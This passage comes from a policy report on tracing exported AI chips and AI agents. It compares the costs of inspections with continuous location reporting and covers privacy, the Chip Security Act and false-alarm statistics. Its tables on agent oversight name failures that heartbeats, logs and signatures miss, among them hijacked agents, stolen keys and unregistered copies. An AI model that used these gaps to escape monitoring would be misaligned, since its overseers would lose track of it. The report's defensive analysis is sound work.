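Avellar and Grunewald call on-site inspections labour-intensive and would keep them for high-risk exports. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that in-person inspections "don't really happen".

A rough price for one visit, using assumed figures, is $20,000:

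- $10,000 for two inspectors at $1,000 a day each, for five days of preparation, travel, inspection and writing up
- $6,000 for flights and hotels
- $4,000 for an interpreter, equipment and local transport

If getting a signed answer from one server takes ten minutes, 60 checks take ten hours, or five hours each if two inspectors split the work. Doing 300 checks instead would add about three days to the visit and roughly $8,000. Checking five times as many servers costs only about 40% more because most of the cost is travel.

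### Cost per chip

Let $V$ be the cost of a visit, $r$ the number of visits to each site per year and $m$ the number of chips at a site. For reporting, let $K$ be the fixed yearly cost, $N$ the number of chips and $a$ the yearly cost per chip of following up alarms. The yearly costs per chip are

$$\text{inspection} = \frac{rV}{m}, \qquad \text{reporting} = \frac{K}{N} + a.$$

The table assumes 2,000 chips per site and spreads $1 million of firmware development over five years. It also assumes one alarm a year for every 100 chips, after automatic repeat measurements have removed brief glitches. Each alarm takes two hours of staff time at $100 an hour, and one alarm in 100 leads to a visit. Together, these assumptions make $a$ equal to $4.

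| Method | 10,000 chips at 5 sites | 1 million chips at 500 sites |
|---|---|---|
| One visit a year | $100,000 ($10 per chip) | $10 million ($10 per chip) |
| Monthly visits | $1.2 million ($120 per chip) | $120 million ($120 per chip) |
| Daily reports, 100 landmarks | $2.7 million ($274 per chip) | $6.7 million ($6.70 per chip) |
| Daily reports, 500 landmarks | $12.7 million ($1,274 per chip) | $16.7 million ($16.70 per chip) |

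With these assumptions, daily reporting becomes cheaper than monthly visits once there are somewhere between 23,000 and 110,000 chips, and cheaper than yearly visits once there are between 450,000 and 2.1 million. Reporting compares better at small sites, because a visit to a site with 200 chips costs $100 per chip.

The number of landmark servers depends on geography and hardly needs to grow with the number of chips. If a million chips each answered five landmarks 20 times a day, each of 100 servers would handle about 12 answers a second, which is little work for an ordinary server.

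Even $16.70 is less than 0.05% of the roughly $37,500 per chip in the diversion to Russia that AI Frontiers described. The price of tracking is unlikely to determine whether a company buys a GPU, at least once the fleet is large.

CSET's researchers compared the two methods by how many diverted chips each found per dollar. One of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that they had simulated more than 10 million scenarios. Inspections didn't beat ping-based verification in any of them.

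Under the assumptions above, the comparison is less clear for a small fleet. Suppose 5% of the 10,000 chips are missing, spread evenly over the five sites. A yearly sample of 60 chips at each site would find about three missing, at about $6,700 per missing chip found. Reporting could flag all 500, at between about $5,500 and $25,500 each. But inspectors who found three chips missing would probably stay and count the rest. If that took three more days, they would find 100 missing chips at each site for about $280 each. Inspection can therefore be better value for a small fleet if the comparison includes the full count that follows a bad sample, though it would still find the losses months later than daily reporting would.

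### Staff and the enforcement budget

Each visit in this example takes ten working days of inspectors' time. If each inspector had 200 days a year for this work, visiting 500 sites once a year would need 25 inspectors, and visiting them monthly would need 300.

Reporting for a million chips would produce 10,000 alarms a year. Checking them would occupy 12 or 13 people, and the resulting 100 visits would occupy another five. With ten times as many alarms, follow-up would require about 175 people and cost $40 million instead of $4 million, more than three times the price of the largest server network. Efforts to reduce the cost of reporting should therefore address false alarms before server prices. An easy first step is to group alarms from GPUs in the same machine, since unplugging one machine can stop eight GPUs from reporting.

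The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027. Monthly visits to 500 sites would take more than a quarter of that, and BIS has many other goods to control. Avellar and Grunewald say that even the full amount wouldn't close the agency's resource gap, so they want exporters and private auditors to do much of the checking. They also suggest having language models review export documents, which would reduce the preparation for each visit.

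The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, found that BIS's enforcement budget had fallen after adjusting for inflation. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases were more than double that yearly budget.

### The burden on honest firms

The figures so far exclude the owner's costs. If hosting a visit takes nine days of staff time at $1,000 a day, it adds $4.50 per chip at a site with 2,000 chips.

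Interrupted work could cost the owner more than the inspectors spend. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU per hour, taking 60 eight-GPU servers offline for ten minutes each loses only $240. But if a training job uses all 2,000 GPUs and must stop for the five hours of checks, the owner loses $30,000. Owners will want checks done during planned maintenance, but inspectors who want surprise can't always agree to that.

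Return requests save inspectors from travelling, and Avellar and Grunewald think they may be cheaper for the owner too. The owner loses about $500 in rent if a GPU is away for a week, or $4,000 if the other seven in its server have to stop as well. Borrowing a spare from BIS would avoid most of this loss. However, US embassies and trade offices would need secure storage and trained staff, which Avellar and Grunewald call "a meaningful administrative investment".

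Continuous reporting requires owners to open their firewalls and explain alarms. If there were one alarm a year for every 100 chips, a site with 2,000 chips would have 20 a year. At two hours each, explaining them would take the owner about a week. The proposed Chip Security Act would require location verification for exported AI chips. According to the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, it gives companies the main responsibility for verification, so they would pay much of the cost.

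Industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association have called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome". Their objection is more convincing about the time needed to comply than about running costs. Transformer reports that the bill allows 180 days after enactment, while major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. But IAPS has estimated that a system using features already in the chips could be ready in as little as six months.

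Delaying exports would cost far more than the tracking. A buyer of 2,000 chips at $37,500 each has $75 million tied up. If that money costs 8% a year, each month of delay costs $500,000, or $250 per chip. Letting shipments continue while manufacturers finish the firmware would save honest buyers more than any cut in spending on landmarks.

Security also adds a cost that is hard to estimate. The R Street Institute argues that adding a network path to the protected part of a GPU would endanger the data it processes. Burga says verification "doesn't really add a new attack surface", unlike a feature that can shut chips down remotely. Burga's view is more convincing if the GPU only signs a number that the CPU passes to it, as Nvidia's GPUs already do for attestation. Even so, a flaw in the firmware would affect every chip that ran it, so the manufacturer would have to keep testing and fixing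 the code for as long as the chips were in use, and an estimate of development costs doesn't include that work.

### Power in a data centre

A GPU that draws 700 watts uses 16.8 kilowatt-hours a day. The table compares this with the energy used for tracking. The estimate for signing is the GPU's full power over an assumed 20 milliseconds. This is too high, because a small security processor does the signing while the rest of the GPU keeps working. The estimate for telemetry is one joule per report, enough to run a 10-watt processor core for a tenth of a second.

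| Activity | Energy per day | Share of the GPU's energy |
|---|---|---|
| One signed answer | 0.004 watt-hours | 0.00002% |
| 20 answers to each of five landmarks | 0.39 watt-hours | 0.002% |
| Telemetry every minute | 0.40 watt-hours | 0.002% |

Minute-by-minute telemetry for a million GPUs would need about 17 kilowatts on average, roughly what 24 of the GPUs draw. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be only about 0.02% of the power all the GPUs draw.

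Identifying a GPU by its manufacturing differences takes more of the GPU's time than a signature does, because the 2.9-second test runs on the GPU itself. Running the test 20 times a day would take up 0.07% of its time, which is a small loss, though an owner would notice it sooner than a signature.

Storing the telemetry is also cheap. At two kilobytes per report, a million GPUs would produce about a petabyte a year. At $0.02 per gigabyte per month, keeping a year's worth would cost about $250,000 a year, or 25 cents per GPU.

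### Batteries and small devices

Power matters much more for a tracker in a crate. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that some of the trackers US authorities hid in server shipments were the size of a smartphone and others were much smaller. Investigators sometimes used both sizes together.

If a battery holds $B$ watt-hours, the tracker sends $n$ reports a day, each report uses $e$ watt-hours and the tracker draws $s$ watts while asleep, the battery lasts

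$$D = \frac{B}{ne + 24s}$$

days. The next table assumes that each report takes 30 seconds at one watt, to find a position and send it, and that the sleeping tracker draws a ten-thousandth of a watt.

| Reports | Phone-sized battery (15 watt-hours) | Small battery (1 watt-hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 30 hours | 2 hours |
| Every hour | 74 days | 5 days |
| Every day | 3.8 years | 3 months |

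A small tracker that reports hourly could run out of battery before its ship crosses the Pacific. If it reported daily, the battery would probably last through the voyage and some weeks in a warehouse, but a smuggler could unpack and move the servers between reports. One compromise is to let the tracker sleep until a motion sensor wakes it.

Poor reception shortens battery life. If a tracker inside a metal container has to search for a signal for five minutes instead of 30 seconds, hourly reports drain the phone-sized battery in about a week.

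Identification on inspection has a clear advantage in power use. A passive radio tag is powered by the reader's signal, so it needs no battery and can still work after years in a crate, though it reports nothing until it is scanned.

The same trade-off affects small chips. In Semiconductor Engineering, Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys warns that built-in radio positioning would shorten battery life and need a lot of software. Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon describes a 2020 study of embedding location tracking, with final programming and testing in secure rooms. This would have raised the price of a microcontroller from $2 to $5. Infineon decided against it and gave its chips a key at the factory, which lets a customer check where a chip came from. The same $3 increase would add less than 0.01% to the price of a GPU.

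### Signatures and logs for agents

Checking an agent's signature takes about a tenth of a millisecond on one processor core. If a company runs 10,000 agents and each sends 1,000 signed requests a day, checking every signature for a year would take about 100 hours of processor time. That would cost around $4 if a core rents for four cents an hour.

Keeping full logs costs much more. If each request makes a model call with 20,000 tokens of input, about 80 kilobytes of text, the agents produce 800 gigabytes of logs a day. At the same price per gigabyte as the GPU telemetry, storing a year of these logs costs about $70,000 a year. Most of each input repeats the previous one, so a log that keeps only new text might be a tenth of the size and cost about $7,000 a year.

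Staff cost more than either. If one agent in 1,000 does something each day that needs half an hour of review, the company needs five hours of staff time a day, or more than $180,000 a year at $100 an hour.

Heartbeats use almost no storage, but false alarms can take up a lot of staff time. Under the Agent Status Protocol's deadline of 2.5 intervals, two lost heartbeats in a row cause a false alarm, but one does not. With a 30-second interval and a 1% chance of losing each heartbeat, 10,000 agents would produce about 2,900 false alarms a day. Spending one minute on each would take 48 hours of work every day. An operator with that many agents needs either software that checks again before alerting anyone or a longer interval. Five-minute heartbeats would cut the work to about five hours a day. However, the average delay between a crash and the alarm would rise from one minute to ten, because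 a crash comes, on average, half an interval after the last heartbeat, leaving two intervals until the deadline.

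## Deciding who must report and who may see the data

Most tracing methods disclose more than their purpose requires. For example, each time a landmark server checks that a chip is not in China, the check also reveals the chip's network address and rough location. Somebody therefore has to decide who receives the extra information. The US Congress is now considering that decision for chips, but the law has settled only small parts of it for agents.

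### What each method discloses

| Method | What it discloses | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading serial numbers | Which machine is in which rack, and whatever else the visitors see | Inspectors, then BIS | During a visit |
| Signed answer during a visit | The chip's identity and firmware | Inspectors, and Nvidia if they check the certificate online | During a visit |
| Timed answer | The chip's identity, network address and maximum distance | Whoever runs the landmark server | At every check, perhaps daily |
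| GPU telemetry | Load, temperature, faults and software versions | The owner, and Nvidia if the owner uses Fleet Intelligence | Continuously |
| Agent's signed request | The agent's provider, or one particular agent if it has its own key | Every site the agent visits | At each request |
| Canary search | Which account received a piece of text | The model vendor, and an authority if the vendor shares the match | After an incident |
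| Heartbeat | That an agent is running | The operator | Every few seconds or minutes |
| Record of actions | Prompts, tool calls and results, often including other people's data | The operator, the model vendor and any monitoring service | Continuously |

An inspection discloses a lot, but only on the day it happens. Inspectors see the building, the cabling and the names of the staff, and the photographs they take stay on file. A single report from a chip discloses much less, but a year of reports shows a pattern.

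GPU load is the most revealing item that chips report. Suppose a company runs 10,000 GPUs at full load for 60 days, and each GPU can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second. Training usually achieves perhaps 40% of that speed, so the total is roughly

$$10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (60 \times 86{,}400) \approx 2 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. Anyone who sees the load can therefore estimate how much computing went into the company's next model, and can guess when training ended. The load alone doesn't prove that the company was training anything, but demand from customers normally rises and falls over the day, and a training run doesn't.

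### When separate records are joined

Suppose an agent with its own key visits a pharmacy, a recruitment site and a divorce lawyer's booking page for the same customer. Each site learns something minor, but if all three sell their logs to one advertising company, the company can use the key to link the visits to one agent and the pharmacy's delivery address to identify the customer. A key that a provider uses for all its customers wouldn't link the visits, but it would also be less useful for finding out who sent the agent.

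Someone can link records in two logs even if the records share no identifier. If a shop receives 1,000 orders a day from agents, spread evenly, it gets about 0.7 orders a minute. Someone with both the shop's log and a model vendor's log could usually work out which account placed an order by comparing the times. If the shop's log gave only the hour, about 42 orders would share each recorded time.

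For chips, the registry makes the other records sensitive because it links each device to a company. Timed answers show where that company's chips are, and telemetry shows when they are busy. Together, the three records show who has computing power and how they use it. Rivals would pay for this information, and a hostile intelligence service might try to steal it.

### Disclosing less

The operator of a landmark server could report to BIS only that a chip is "outside restricted countries", and hand over the measurements only when a chip fails the check. Timing placed the rented B200 to within 44 km, which is far more precise than BIS needs for a chip that is clearly not in China. The operator would still need to keep the signed answers for a few months so that someone could check a result the chip's owner disputed.

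Agents can report their state without describing their work, as the MUSLIM assistant does on its status page. An operator using the Agent Status Protocol could send a task number instead of a description that might contain a customer's name. These reports can reveal a crash but are little help in working out what a hijacked agent did.

Selective disclosure lets an agent prove one fact from a credential and hide the others. The IETF's SD-JWT format does this as follows:

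1. The issuer adds a random number to each claim, such as a spending limit or the customer's name, and computes a digest of the result.
2. The issuer signs the list of digests.
3. The agent gives the shop the signed list, the spending limit and that claim's random number.
4. The shop recomputes the digest and confirms that it is on the list.

Without the random numbers, the shop could try common surnames until one produced a matching digest. But the signed list is itself distinctive, so two shops that compared records would still recognise the same agent. An issuer can prevent this by supplying a batch of credentials, one for each site, each with fresh random numbers. If the issuer records which customer received which batch, investigators can still trace the agent by asking the issuer.

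A canary search protects privacy because the vendor searches its own logs, so other customers' prompts never leave the company. But a search by meaning can wrongly match hundreds of sessions, and the vendor's staff may have to read some of them. An authority could also misuse the method, for instance by requesting a search for a sentence from a leaked memo to find the journalist who pasted it into a chatbot. Vendors should therefore ask for evidence of an incident before they search, and log each request in a record that an outsider can audit.

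### The backdoor dispute

A backdoor is a hidden way around a device's security, and a kill switch lets someone disable the device remotely. Both became part of the debate over chip tracking within three months of the Chip Security Act's introduction in May 2025.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful GPU that Nvidia had designed for sale in China under US export rules. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

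A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a post opposing backdoors and kill switches. He argued that attackers would eventually find any remote control built into a chip, and that foreign customers would stop trusting American hardware. He compared such controls to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government design that would have let officials decrypt phone calls. A researcher found a serious flaw in that design. Reber accepted features like those for finding a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them.

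Supporters of tracking reply that a location check doesn't give anyone remote control of the chip. Signing a landmark's nonce doesn't let anyone read the owner's data or switch the chip off. This answers Reber's point about control but doesn't fully answer the one about trust, because the H20 episode showed that a foreign government could object to a feature that didn't yet exist. It also doesn't address Reber's distinction between a feature the owner chooses and one a government requires.

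The chip industry also doubted that the technology would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his remark from an interview with MIT Technology Review.

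Nvidia never put this in writing and didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment, and Foster has an interest in the bill passing. But the account is plausible, since a prototype already runs on the H100 and Nvidia has its own location software. It weakens the claim that tracking is "infeasible" more than the claim that it is "untested", because nobody has published a test of tracking against owners trying to defeat it.

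Critics fear that tracking chips will lead to controlling them remotely, and the next plan from Foster, a sponsor of the tracking bill, gives them some support. Newsroom America reports that Foster intends to propose licences for operating advanced GPUs, which would have to be verified before a chip could connect to a network. That requirement is much closer to a kill switch than requiring a chip to answer a ping.

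### What the Chip Security Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 rewrite of the bill, lists four ways to secure exported AI chips, which differ greatly in what they disclose. FDD Action, a campaign group that supports the bill, described it more narrowly in its *Action Alert* (2026), as requiring chipmakers to adopt technical security measures.

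| Option | What it involves | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site | Everything visible on the day |
| Certification | A US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, confirms that it controls the chips and can account for them all | Little beyond the company's statement |
| Ping-based check | The chip answers a trusted landmark server | Identity, network address and maximum distance at every check |
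| Other means | Anything else that the Commerce Department decides can verify location "with significant confidence" | Depends on the method |

Certification discloses the least, but only American companies and their subsidiaries can use it. A US cloud company could vouch for its GPUs in Malaysia, while a Malaysian rival would have to accept audits, pings or some other check. The reason is security, since US authorities can more easily punish an American company for a false statement. Foreign firms would still disclose more than their American competitors.

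The draft exempts companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. It requires anyone with an export licence to tell BIS promptly if they have credible information that a chip has moved, changed users or been tampered with. A chip that stops reporting might not trigger this requirement, because missing reports alone are weak evidence of any of these.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 deals more directly with chips that stop responding. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause that would require Commerce to make a rule requiring reports to BIS whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a country of concern. The rule would first allow reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. After that, a company would have to report that its chips had stopped responding, even if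 it did not know why.

Rehman, who has no legal training, makes three criticisms of the bill. It calls for "periodic" audits, which could be announced in advance. It gives Commerce up to a year to require the first mechanisms, compared with 180 days in the original bill, and improved ones might not be required for about four years. And it lets Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and user but doesn't require one. The last point is probably the most important for enforcement, because audits and pings both depend on such a record.

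A compulsory record would need better privacy rules than the July 2025 draft contains. The draft sets no limit on how long Commerce may keep the record or which other agencies may see it. It directs Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it introduces the later, enhanced mechanisms, but not for the first round of location checks.

The draft's protection against kill switches is also limited. Under its final clause, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require:

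- a kill switch, or geofencing, which restricts where a chip will work
- anything else that could hinder a chip's functions or weaken its cybersecurity
- location-checking hardware on the chip

This would stop Commerce from treating the Act as an instruction to demand a kill switch, but a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily, and Commerce could try to require one under a different law. The draft appears to drop an earlier instruction to study ways of modifying how illegally acquired chips work, which was the part of the bill closest to what Nvidia feared.

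### The bill on 5 December 2026

The Act is not yet law, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The chairman, Brian Mast, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters need confidence that AI chips won't reach the Chinese military.

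Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June its lead sponsor, Huizenga, drafted a version for this purpose, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which would first have Commerce assess possible mechanisms and report to Congress. In July, Beijing objected to plans to add this and two other chip bills to the defence bill, according to Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*.

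The bills gained momentum in November after allegations that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Lawmakers and campaigners told Reuters that the allegations made legislation more likely (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026).

On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach the three bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that congressional leaders might release the combined text within days. Both chambers would still have to pass it, and President Trump would have to sign it. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes a campaigner who sees up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures will pass.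 Until the text is released, people outside the negotiations can't be sure which deadlines and privacy clauses remain.

### Remote users and Nvidia's new requirement

None of the Act's location checks would detect a barred customer renting a lawfully placed chip over the internet. The Commerce Department's remote access rules, issued in November 2026, address this gap. NVIDIA says it is applying them worldwide and wants Congress to give them a firm basis in law. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the three bills, also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips in foreign data centres, according to Faisal.

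Controlling remote access to chips requires different information from tracking where they are. A cloud company has to know who its customers are and, if a customer resells computing time, who buys it. These identity checks affect many more people than location checks do, including researchers and small firms that will never own a GPU. A cloud company can establish who users are without learning what they are computing, so identity checks and workload monitoring should stay separate.

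Nvidia announced its own requirement on 30 November, the week Huang was due to testify to Congress, as Dille (2026) noted in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*. Neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, will have to use Fleet Intelligence if they are outside the United States. Nvidia says the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. This wording suggests that BIS will see the results during an audit rather than receive them continuously.

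Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold. The announcement gave no start date for the requirement and no penalty for refusing. The requirement is a change from the position in Reber's post, since these companies will no longer be able to choose whether to use the software. Nvidia can still argue that it has kept its promise about kill switches, because Fleet Intelligence can read a server's settings but can't change them.

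The software collects much more than an export audit needs. BIS has no obvious use for a GPU's temperature or minute-by-minute load, but the software sends both to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia has invested in several neoclouds, so a provider might reasonably worry that a part-owner of its competitors could see how busy it was. Nvidia could largely resolve this by letting providers send only the signed identity and the location result.

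### Who should run the system

CSET wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, and a third party to operate the landmark servers. A single responsible body would help because chips change hands. The manufacturer knows the first buyer, a distributor knows the second and a cloud company may know the third, so each can report its own sale without anyone knowing where the chip is now. The single body would be accountable for any missing record.

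The argument for a third-party operator is based on conflicts of interest. Nvidia has the technical knowledge, but it earns money from the customers it would be reporting. A chip's owner has an even stronger reason to hide a failure. BIS has no such reason, but foreign companies and governments may refuse to let a US enforcement agency's servers contact their data centres every day.

A third party would also make it easier to keep records apart. The landmark operator needs each chip's public key and the limits of the area where the chip should be, but not the owner's name, while the registry needs the name but not the timing data. If the operator sends the registry only the identifiers of chips that fail, a thief who broke into just one of their systems would get much less than a full map.

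The drawback of this separation is that investigators have to go to two organisations before they can act. Its value also depends on who chooses and pays the third party. The "friendly" auditor that a defendant allegedly arranged in the Super Micro case was also nominally independent. BIS or the responsible body should therefore appoint the third party, and the companies under inspection shouldn't be able to replace it.

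### Laws on agents' logs and identity

No similar body exists for agents, and the laws that affect them mostly concern particular uses. The EU AI Act requires automatic logs only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. These systems must be able to record events that help identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and the provider must give regulators access on a reasoned request.

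These duties were set to start in August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. An agent that buys kettles or writes code will usually not be high-risk, so the logging duties won't apply to it even after those dates.

Since 2 August 2026, a broader duty has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. If this rule had been in force in February, it might have required crabby-rathbun to declare that it was software, but Shambaugh had already guessed that. The Act doesn't require an agent to name its operator or carry an identifier that can be traced to the operator. Providers must register many high-risk systems in an EU database, but the entry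 covers the system as a whole, not each running copy.

California has a narrower disclosure law. Since 2019, it has banned bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law doesn't require the bot to name its operator either.

China's labelling rules go a little further towards identification. Since September 2025, AI-generated files have had to carry hidden data that includes the service provider's name or code. Like a signature under Web Bot Auth, this data identifies the provider but not the customer. If a user asks for content without a visible label, the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

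The closest thing to a compulsory agent identifier is in EU finance, where an investment firm that reports a trade to its regulator must identify the person or algorithm responsible for the decision. The regulator can trace the trade to a particular program, but the other party to the trade never sees the identifier. A similar rule could work for agents that make payments, since banks already report to regulators and know their customers.

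None of these laws gives model vendors a general duty to keep the prompts that a canary search needs, and EU data protection law requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer have a good reason to hold it. A vendor could argue that tracing harmful agents is such a reason, but it would have to justify how long it kept the data. Keeping every customer's full prompts for six months would be much harder to defend than keeping only account numbers and times for that long.

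## Combining the methods and acting on alarms

No single check catches every failure, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend layering several. Delay-based checks would run continuously, occasional video checks would back them up, and inspectors would visit high-risk sites and any site where something looked wrong. A complete scheme also needs checks on customers and a fixed sequence of steps to follow when a chip or an agent stops responding.

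### What each method catches

The table assumes that each method works about as well as it can. That means inspectors collect signed answers from randomly chosen chips, landmark servers time signed answers every day, nobody has extracted a GPU's key, and someone follows up each alarm. "Caught late" means that someone discovers the failure only after a long delay or after the agent has had time to do harm.

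| Failure | Inspection | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion in transit | Caught late. Inspectors find the chip missing when they visit its declared site. | Caught late. The chip misses the deadline for its first answer. |
| Diversion after installation | Caught late. The next visit may be months away. | Caught. The chip misses its next daily report or answers too slowly. |
| Substitution by dummies | Caught. A dummy can't sign a nonce. | Caught late. The real chip misses its deadline, but nothing shows that a fake has replaced it. |
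| Lawful chips rented to barred users | Missed. The chip is where it should be. | Missed. The chip answers from the right place. |
| Agent with no identifier | Caught late. There is no signature to check, but a vendor may find a canary in its logs. | Missed. Nobody expects a report from it. |
| Stolen agent key | Missed. The signature is valid. | Caught late. Other sites hold signed requests that the operator's own log lacks. |
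| Hijacked agent with a valid key | Missed. The right agent is using the right key. | Caught late. Heartbeats look normal, but the record of actions may show a change. |
| Crash or hang | Caught late. People notice when they next need the agent. | Caught. The heartbeat or the progress counter stops. |
| Unregistered copy | Caught late. The operator may find it by comparing the registry with what is running. | Missed. The status server isn't expecting its heartbeats. |

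Only the rented chips escape both methods. Reporting is faster for installed chips and crashed agents because a missing report triggers the alarm. Inspection works better for dummies and unregistered agents because it doesn't depend on anyone expecting a message.

Neither method covers a chip's journey well. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips through purchase orders, bills of lading and warehouse receipts. They rate this method's effectiveness as low because smugglers can forge documents. Still, a mismatch between the carrier's records and the export licence could give investigators a lead weeks before the first missed report.

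### Checks on customers and computing time

The search for barred companies that rent lawful chips usually starts with a know-your-customer check, in which the seller establishes who is buying. Avellar and Grunewald propose a stricter version for high-risk sales. The exporter would collect the buyer's registration number, owners, directors and intended use, and compare them with government lists such as BIS's Entity List, which names organisations subject to special licence requirements. The exporter would also look for warning signs, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business. A cloud company could run the same checks on customers who rent its GPUs.

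An independent auditor could then confirm that the company made the checks and didn't avoid learning awkward facts about a customer. Avellar and Grunewald rate the checks and the audits as moderately effective. The databases used for the checks may not show who really owns a company, and a check made before a sale can't detect that a customer will later pass the computing time on to someone else. Avellar and Grunewald give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business, because a smuggler can set up a front company whose business matches the declared use.

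A provisioning audit measures how much computing a cloud company has supplied to each customer. The company calculates this from its allocation logs and bills, using the same multiplication that an outsider could use to estimate the size of a training run from GPU load. Suppose an export licence barred a cloud company from supplying any foreign customer with more than $10^{25}$ operations a quarter. A customer who rented 4,000 GPUs for 90 days and ran them at 40% of their peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations a second each would use about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations and break the limit. If the customer instead rented 1,000 GPUs from each of four companies, each company would record only $3.1 \times 10^{24}$. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want cloud companies to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

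The auditor should also check the total GPU-hours billed, because a dishonest cloud company could leave a customer out of its records. A site with 2,000 GPUs can supply at most 4.32 million GPU-hours in 90 days. If telemetry showed that the GPUs were busy 95% of the time and the bills covered only 3 million GPU-hours, the company would have to explain the other 1.1 million or so. Continuous reporting can therefore support the audit even though it can't identify the customer. The auditor needs only the quarterly total, so the company could keep its minute-by-minute load private.

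These checks work best against customers who need a lot of computing. Avellar and Grunewald warn that some of the most worrying uses, including weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount.

### Three hundred missing chips in a fleet of 10,000

Suppose a registry lists 10,000 chips, and smugglers have diverted 300 that no longer answer. On any given day, 0.5% of the honest chips also miss their report because of repairs, power cuts or network faults. The number of honest silences is

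$$9{,}700 \times 0.005 \approx 49.$$

The day's list therefore has about 349 silent chips, of which 300, or 86%, are really missing.

Without reporting, inspectors could check 60 chips at random. The sampling formula gives them about an 84% chance of finding at least one missing chip, and they would find 1.8 on average. If they instead drew 60 chips from the list of silent ones, they would find about 52 missing chips. Inspectors can therefore use reporting to decide which chips to check, then gather evidence on whether those chips are missing.

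The result depends heavily on how many chips smugglers have taken.

| Diverted chips | Honest silences that day | Share of silent chips that are really missing | Chance that 60 random checks find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 49 | 86% | 84% |
| 30 | 50 | 38% | 16% |
| 3 | 50 | 6% | 2% |

With only three diverted chips, investigators who acted on every missed report would be wrong 94% of the time. If honest chips fail independently, waiting a day helps a great deal, because the expected number that miss two reports in a row is $10{,}000 \times 0.005^2$, or about 0.25. The three diverted chips would then usually be the only ones left on the list. Over a year, honest chips would miss about 18,000 reports but would miss two in a row only about 90 times. That is close to the yearly rate of one alarm per 100 chips assumed in the cost estimates.

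Some honest faults last longer. For example, a GPU waiting for a spare part will still be silent the next day. In the first example, if 10 of the 49 honest silences are of this kind, about 310 chips remain on the list after a second day, and 97% of them are missing.

There doesn't seem to be a published figure for how often honest AI chips would miss a daily check, so the 0.5% is only an assumption. CSET recommends that regulators at first let each responsible company choose its own location verification method, and consider requiring particular methods after a testing period. Regulators could use that period to measure how often honest chips stop responding and for how long.

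The list also leaves out any chip whose key a smuggler has stolen, because another machine is answering for it. Inspectors should therefore save some checks for chips that appear to be fine. If they used 20 of the 60 checks this way, they would still find about 34 missing chips with the other 40.

### When a whole site goes silent

Now suppose the 10,000 chips are registered to five sites with 2,000 each, and smugglers have diverted 60 from each site. If a digger cuts the cable to one site, all 2,000 chips registered there go silent, including 1,940 that were not diverted. The other four sites add 240 diverted chips and about 39 that are silent for other reasons. The list of silent chips now has about 2,279 entries, and the share that were diverted has dropped from 86% to 13%.

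Such a day can't be predicted from the average number of silences. If each site lost its connection on 0.5% of days and chips never failed in any other way, there would be an average of 49 honest silences a day. But there would be none on about 97.5% of days, and at least 1,940 on about nine days a year. Waiting for a second missed report wouldn't help much, because the calculation that squared 0.5% works only for independent faults, and a site that is offline today may well be offline tomorrow.

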